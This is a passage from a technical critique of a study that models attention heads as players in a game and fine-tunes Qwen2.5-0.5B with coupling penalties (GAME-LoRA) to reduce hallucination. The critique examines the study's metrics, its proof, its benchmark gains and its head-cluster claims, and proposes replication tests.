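ωᵢⱼ = ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖),

where ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The gradient coupling compares the training signals that reach the two heads,

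ρᵢⱼ = gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖), with gᵢ = Wᵢᵀη,

where η is the gradient of the loss. (The definition takes η at the logits, but a vector as long as the vocabulary doesn't fit Wᵢ, so the gradient at the residual stream is probably meant.) Both scores run from −1 to 1. The matrix entry and the total interaction strength are then

Gᵢⱼ = ωᵢⱼρᵢⱼ and Γ = √(2 Σᵢ<ⱼ Gᵢⱼ²).

Chakrabarti and Balachundar multiply the scores because they expect heads to interfere with each other only if they both write in similar directions and receive similar gradients. But two negative scores also have a positive product, so a pair with ω = −0.4 and ρ = −0.5 has the same G of 0.2 as a pair with ω = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5. A rise in G can therefore mean that two output matrices have become more alike or more opposed.

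This is likely to happen often, because the gradient coupling contains the same output matrices as the weight coupling. If η pointed in every direction equally often, the average of gᵢ·gⱼ, divided by the typical lengths of gᵢ and gⱼ, would be exactly ωᵢⱼ. G would then be roughly ω², which is positive whether the heads are aligned or opposed. The gradient coupling is therefore not independent evidence that two heads interact.

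G also depends on each head's internal coordinates, even though rotating them leaves the head's function unchanged. If two heads have the same output matrix, ω = ρ = 1. Rotating the second head's internal coordinates by 90 degrees, two dimensions at a time, makes ω, ρ and G zero.

The model in the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, avoids part of this problem. According to Qwen's description of the model, each layer has 14 query heads but only two key-value heads, so each set of seven query heads shares one value matrix and one set of internal coordinates. Rotating the shared space leaves G unchanged for pairs within a set. But for the 49 pairs that combine heads from different sets, G partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

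### The game and the bound

In a potential game, every player's incentive to change agrees with the slope of one shared function. Here, the players are the heads, and each head's choice is its own weights θᵢ. Its private cost is

Cᵢ = πᵢ × loss + (α/2)‖θᵢ‖²,

where πᵢ is a fixed positive share of the model's loss and α sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. Because every head's cost contains the same loss, they all effectively minimise

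Φ = loss + (α/2) Σᵢ ‖θᵢ‖²/πᵢ.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Where the gradient of Φ is zero, no head can do better, to first order, by making a small change to its own weights, so the point is a local Nash equilibrium in this limited sense. The mathematics is correct, but it would work equally well for neurons, layers or two random halves of the weights, so it doesn't show that heads compete.

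The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Chakrabarti and Balachundar define the cost as the loss, plus β_R times the redundancy among the heads, plus β_C times the information that the heads keep about the input. They measure redundancy by the total correlation of the heads' outputs Z given the input X,

Σᵢ H(Zᵢ|X) − H(Z₁, …, Z_H|X).

In an ordinary transformer, however, the input fully determines every head's output, so once the input is given, even two identical heads count as having no redundancy. This term can be nonzero only if there is a source of randomness, such as dropout during fine-tuning.

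Their main theorem is that

price of anarchy ≤ (1 + β_R + β_C) / (1 − (L/α)Γ²), provided that Γ² < α/L,

where L limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. If β_R + β_C = 0.2 and (L/α)Γ² = 0.2, the bound is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. With no coupling at all, it is 1.2. Reducing Γ thus lowers a ceiling on the inefficiency, though the actual inefficiency may already be far below it.

The theorem's stated assumptions are that L exists and that the output matrices have limited size. The proof in the appendix relies on a much stronger assumption, which is false in general: that changing head i alters the gradient for head j by at most L|Gᵢⱼ| per unit of change. The heads' outputs are added together before they reach the loss, so changing one head changes the model's error and therefore the gradients for the others, even when two heads write at right angles and Gᵢⱼ is zero.

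Even with this assumption, the printed proof doesn't establish the bound. One step adds α/2 times the squared distance between the equilibrium and the optimum. A later step bounds this squared distance by 2/α times the sum of their costs, so the added term can be as large as the equilibrium cost, but the proof then drops it. With the term included, the inequality only bounds the equilibrium cost by itself plus some other quantities, which is true however inefficient the equilibrium is. A different proof may exist, but this one gives no reason to think that Γ controls the inefficiency.

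The theorem's bound on hallucination is also too weak to be useful. Chakrabarti and Balachundar count a prediction as a hallucination if its total variation distance from the true distribution, which runs from 0 to 1, is at least δ. They show that the probability of this is at most C/(2δ²), where C is the total cost. Even at δ = 1, this bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if C is below 2 nats. The loss alone is probably higher than that, since the fine-tuned model scores 0.786 bits per byte on WikiText, or about 2.2 nats per token at four bytes per token.

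### What the penalties reward

The training method, GAME-LoRA, builds on LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small low-rank corrections to them. Chakrabarti and Balachundar trained these corrections for the query, key, value and output matrices in all 24 layers. They report using 20 million tokens from The Pile, a large text collection, but they also report 19,531 steps with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, which would be 320 million tokens. They computed both penalties only in layer 19.

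The log-determinant penalty is −log det(G + 0.01 I), where I is the identity matrix. For two heads, ignoring the small constant, it is −log(1 − G₁₂²), which is zero when the coupling G₁₂ is zero and rises as G₁₂ moves away from zero in either direction. The penalty therefore pushes every coupling towards zero.

The other penalty adapts Barlow Twins, a method for learning image representations. For every pair of heads, it standardises the 64 numbers in each head's internal output, calculates the 64 × 64 matrix Ĉ of correlations between the two heads, and penalises its squared distance from the identity matrix, ‖Ĉ − I‖². The original method compares two altered versions of the same picture, which should have the same representation. Heads are supposed to differ, yet this penalty is lowest when they are copies of each other, because two standardised features with a correlation of 1 are identical.

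| Outputs of the two heads | Penalty with target I | Penalty with target 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with 64 mutually uncorrelated features | 0 | 64 |
| Completely uncorrelated with each other | 64 | 0 |

Chakrabarti and Balachundar defend the identity target by arguing that heads need a common set of features. They say that with a target of zero, rotating the heads' features could hide shared information. But rotating uncorrelated features doesn't change the sum of the squared correlations, so two heads with identical information would still have a penalty of 64. Chakrabarti and Balachundar also report that a target of zero made hallucination scores 3–5% worse, which is a practical reason for their choice but doesn't show that the penalty reduces redundancy.

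In practice, training may stay far from the point where all heads are copies of each other. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), the same authors with the second name spelled differently, used the same target between parallel streams in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*. These streams are separately adapted passes through the whole model, and adding the penalty reduced a measure of their similarity from 0.35 to 0.15. The effect on heads therefore has to be measured rather than inferred from the formula.

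GAME-LoRA also gives the Barlow Twins penalty less weight for pairs of heads with a high G, which is meant to preserve existing pairings. With the published settings, the weight is 0.978 at G = 0 and never falls below 0.929, a difference of about 5%. This seems too small to determine which heads group together. But if the training gradient also passes through the weights, training can lower the penalty directly by raising G.

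### Earlier penalties on similar heads

Penalties of this kind were already in use in 2018, when *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization* trained translation models with penalties on heads that have similar value vectors, attended positions or outputs. On Chinese–English translation, the output penalty raised the BLEU score from 24.13 to 24.78, the value penalty to 24.64 and the position penalty to 24.42. No combination beat the output penalty alone. With the output penalty on all attention layers, BLEU rose by 0.52 to 0.87 across two language pairs and two model sizes. *Low Rank Factorization for Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) tried similar penalties on attended positions and on the document embeddings that different attention patterns produce.

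Li and colleagues' measurements show that such a penalty can easily have an effect its name doesn't suggest, in this case making the heads' outputs partly oppose one another. They report disagreement as e^D, where D is minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of heads, including each head paired with itself. Eight heads at right angles to one another therefore score e^(−1/8) = 0.882. The unpenalised model already scored 0.882 for values and 0.881 for outputs, so its heads were, on average, already at right angles. With the output penalty, the score was 0.997, which Li and colleagues interpret as almost perpendicular outputs. But that score implies an average cosine of about −0.14 between different heads, close to the lowest possible value for eight vectors, −1/7.

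They also concluded from a score of 0.007 that nearly all heads attend to the same positions. But the score is based on overlap summed over the whole sentence, without adjusting for length. A score of 0.007 corresponds to a total overlap of about 5, or 0.2 per token in a 25-token sentence. If all heads focused on the same single token, the overlap would be 1 per token.

Chakrabarti and Balachundar used the output version as a baseline, and it improved their hallucination scores by only 1.5%. They applied it to one layer with a weight of 0.1 during a short fine-tuning run, while Li and colleagues applied it to many layers with a weight of 1.0 throughout training.

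### Benchmark scores

The next table compares GAME-LoRA with plain LoRA fine-tuning on the same data. The last column gives the best scores from the same researchers' 2025 method, which penalises similarity between parallel streams rather than between heads.

| Benchmark | Plain LoRA | GAME-LoRA | Relative change | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.458 | 0.491 | +7% | 0.516 |
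| HaluEval, question answering | 0.376 | 0.445 | +18% | 0.451 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.438 | 0.500 | +14% | 0.502 |
| MemoTrap | 0.642 | 0.650 | +1% | 0.689 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 0.252 | 0.263 | +4% | 0.269 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 0.401 | 0.412 | +3% | 0.442 |

The reported 8% reduction in hallucination is the average of the relative changes. In absolute terms, the average score rose by 3.2 points. On five knowledge benchmarks, the average relative change was −0.1%.

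Most of the improvement comes from HaluEval, in which a model judges whether a text contains invented information. Guessing yes or no would score about 0.5 if true and invented texts were equally common. The plain model scored below 0.5 on all three parts, and GAME-LoRA raised its scores towards 0.5 but never above it. The model may have become less biased towards one answer, or better at following the answer format, without getting better at recognising false statements.

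Several details make the gains less certain:

- With 1,024 test items per benchmark, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 0.02 if one treats the two sets of answers as independent. Only the gains on question answering and summaries are more than twice that.
- The researchers tried about 20 settings for each method and kept those with the best hallucination scores among settings that roughly preserved knowledge. The stable knowledge scores are therefore partly a result of this selection.
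- The main results table refers to three seeds, while the appendix gives a single seed, 42, for nearly all evaluations. It is unclear whether the researchers trained the model more than once.
- Small changes to the method have large effects. Applying the Barlow Twins penalty to layers 18 and 19 lowered the question-answering score by 1.6%, relative to GAME-LoRA, while applying it to layers 16 to 19 raised it by 28.6%.

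For the larger Qwen2.5-3B, Chakrabarti and Balachundar report only three benchmarks and call the results preliminary. The score on HaluEval question answering rose from 0.378 to 0.429, while two knowledge scores fell, one from 0.188 to 0.184 and the other from 0.697 to 0.684.

The gains may still be real, since the penalties could act as useful regularisation, but the gains don't show that heads form coalitions. The 2025 method did slightly better on all six benchmarks without any penalty between heads, although its scores come from the best number of streams for each task. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar also wrote in 2025 that heads show "interference dynamics" that need a separate theory.

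### Does lower coupling explain the gains?

To connect the scores with the theory, Chakrabarti and Balachundar plotted the change in hallucination against Γ over their training runs and fitted the curve a − λ/(1 − cΓ), with an R² of 0.53 and p < 0.05. They call Γ a causal predictor of hallucination and say the result is "not merely correlation".

The fit doesn't support the claim that Γ affects benchmark scores. Points from the same training run are not independent, and both Γ and the scores change during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Showing a causal effect would require changing Γ while keeping the amount of training and the other penalty the same. The fit doesn't test the theorem's formula either. The theorem contains Γ² where the fitted curve has Γ, and with cΓ around 0.2, a short stretch of the curve is almost straight, so many other formulas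 would fit about as well.

### Four clusters in layer 19

The evidence for coalitions comes from the matrix G for layer 19, measured before and after fine-tuning with GAME-LoRA. Coupling had looked diffuse before fine-tuning. Chakrabarti and Balachundar applied spectral biclustering, which groups the rows and columns of a matrix at the same time, to the final matrix and found four clusters. Coupling rose by 0.010 on average for the 24 pairs of heads within clusters, while the average change for the 67 other pairs was about zero. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, gave p = 0.000002 for this difference.

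These numbers add up to 91 pairs, but the study describes the layer as having 16 heads, which would make 120. Qwen's figure of 14 heads resolves this, because 14 heads form exactly 91 pairs. If four clusters divide up 14 heads and contain 24 pairs in total, their sizes can only be 6, 4, 3 and 1, so one of the four "coalitions" is a single head.

The main problem is that the researchers chose the clusters using the final coupling matrix and then tested whether coupling within them had grown. Pairs whose coupling happened to grow are more likely to have high final coupling, and therefore to be put in the same cluster. Coupling within clusters will therefore tend to show growth even if the changes are random.

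A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that every pair's coupling changes at random and that the clustering picks the 24 pairs with the highest final values. If the changes vary as much as the starting values do, the test typically gives a p-value of about 0.0000006, which is smaller than the reported one. If they vary only a third as much, the p-value is about 0.03. The calculation overstates the effect, because real clustering has to group whole heads and can't choose pairs this freely. Still, the reported p-value can't be trusted without knowing how much the couplings varied.

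The same selection affects two of the study's figures. If the "before" matrix lists its heads in the order found for the final matrix, any groups it had will look scattered. The other figure shows some pairs strengthening and others weakening from early in training. Random paths would also appear to separate if they were sorted by where they end up.

The test also treats the 91 pairs as independent, although each head belongs to 13 of them, so a change in one head's output matrix can move 13 values together. A better test would shuffle the heads between clusters of the same sizes, which is possible in 840,840 ways. It would also have to repeat the clustering on simulated data, because shuffling alone doesn't remove the selection effect.

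The clusters may partly reflect the model's architecture. Heads that share a value matrix also share internal coordinates, so couplings between them may behave differently from couplings between other heads. The cluster sizes of 6, 4, 3 and 1 could fit within the two sets of seven heads, as 6 + 1 and 4 + 3. The sizes alone don't show whether the clusters follow this division, but a list of each cluster's members would.

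### Coupling and redundancy

The coalition result also seems to contradict the theory. The theorem favours a low Γ, and the log-determinant penalty pushes couplings towards zero, but the study presents stronger coupling within clusters as a success. The fitted curve implies that Γ is about 0.83, or a typical coupling of 0.06 per pair. If the 24 pairs within clusters started at that level and grew by 0.010 while the others stayed the same, Γ would rise to about 0.87. Γ could still fall if the other couplings moved closer to zero, and their average change might not reveal this because increases and decreases can cancel. Measuring Γ for this layer before and after training would show whether it rose or fell.

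In the appendix, Chakrabarti and Balachundar answer that coupling differs from redundancy. Two heads with a high G influence each other's training but may do complementary work, such as tracking the subject and the object of a sentence. They think heads with a low G are more likely to be free-riders, because nothing in ordinary training stops them from duplicating each other. They report that putting more of the penalty on strongly coupled pairs instead made hallucination scores 2.1% worse and knowledge scores 1.8% worse.

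The distinction between helpful and wasteful coupling is reasonable, since earlier sections gave examples of heads that depend on each other without being redundant. But the main text uses G and Γ as stand-ins for redundancy and says that a high Γ signals coordination failure. If strong coupling can be either helpful or wasteful, then Γ doesn't measure inefficiency, and the bound penalises both kinds. If Γ does measure inefficiency, stronger coupling within clusters should make the model worse. The theory would need a separate measure, because G can't distinguish the two kinds of coupling.

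G also does not give the value of any group, which a coalition claim requires. Chowdhury and colleagues at least ablated their groups of neurons, but the layer 19 result rests only on pairwise similarities between heads' output matrices and between their gradients. It could at most show that fine-tuning produced communities of heads with similar weights and training signals.

### What would settle the matter

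No independent replication seems to have appeared, but one would require fairly little compute, since the model is small and fine-tuning takes only 20 million tokens.

The clusters need to be tested on data that wasn't used to find them. A better approach than splitting the texts is to fine-tune the same starting model several times with different seeds, find the clusters in one run, and test whether the same pairs of heads gain coupling in the others. Splitting the texts would not be enough because weight coupling doesn't depend on the text. If the clusters differ between runs, fine-tuning could still be forming coalitions in places that vary by chance, but showing this would require a null distribution for each run.

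The most important control is plain LoRA fine-tuning. The published comparison is between the original model and the model after GAME-LoRA, and any fine-tuning might produce the same clusters. Chakrabarti and Balachundar also trained versions with only one of the penalties, so calculating G for those would show whether either penalty is responsible. The other 23 layers are also useful for comparison, since they received trainable corrections but no penalty of their own. All these comparisons should use a coupling measure that doesn't depend on internal coordinates, such as one based on OV matrices.

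An experimenter would have to ablate the clusters to find out whether they are coalitions. Layer 19 has 14 heads and therefore only 16,384 possible sets of working heads, few enough to measure the model's performance with each. These measurements would give the value of each cluster, the value of each of its members alone, and the same figures for every other set of equal size in the layer. The cluster of six could be compared with all 3,002 other sets of six. A coalition's value should exceed the sum of its members' separate values by an unusually large amount, on more than one performance scale, and this surplus should be larger after GAME-LoRA than after plain fine-tuning.
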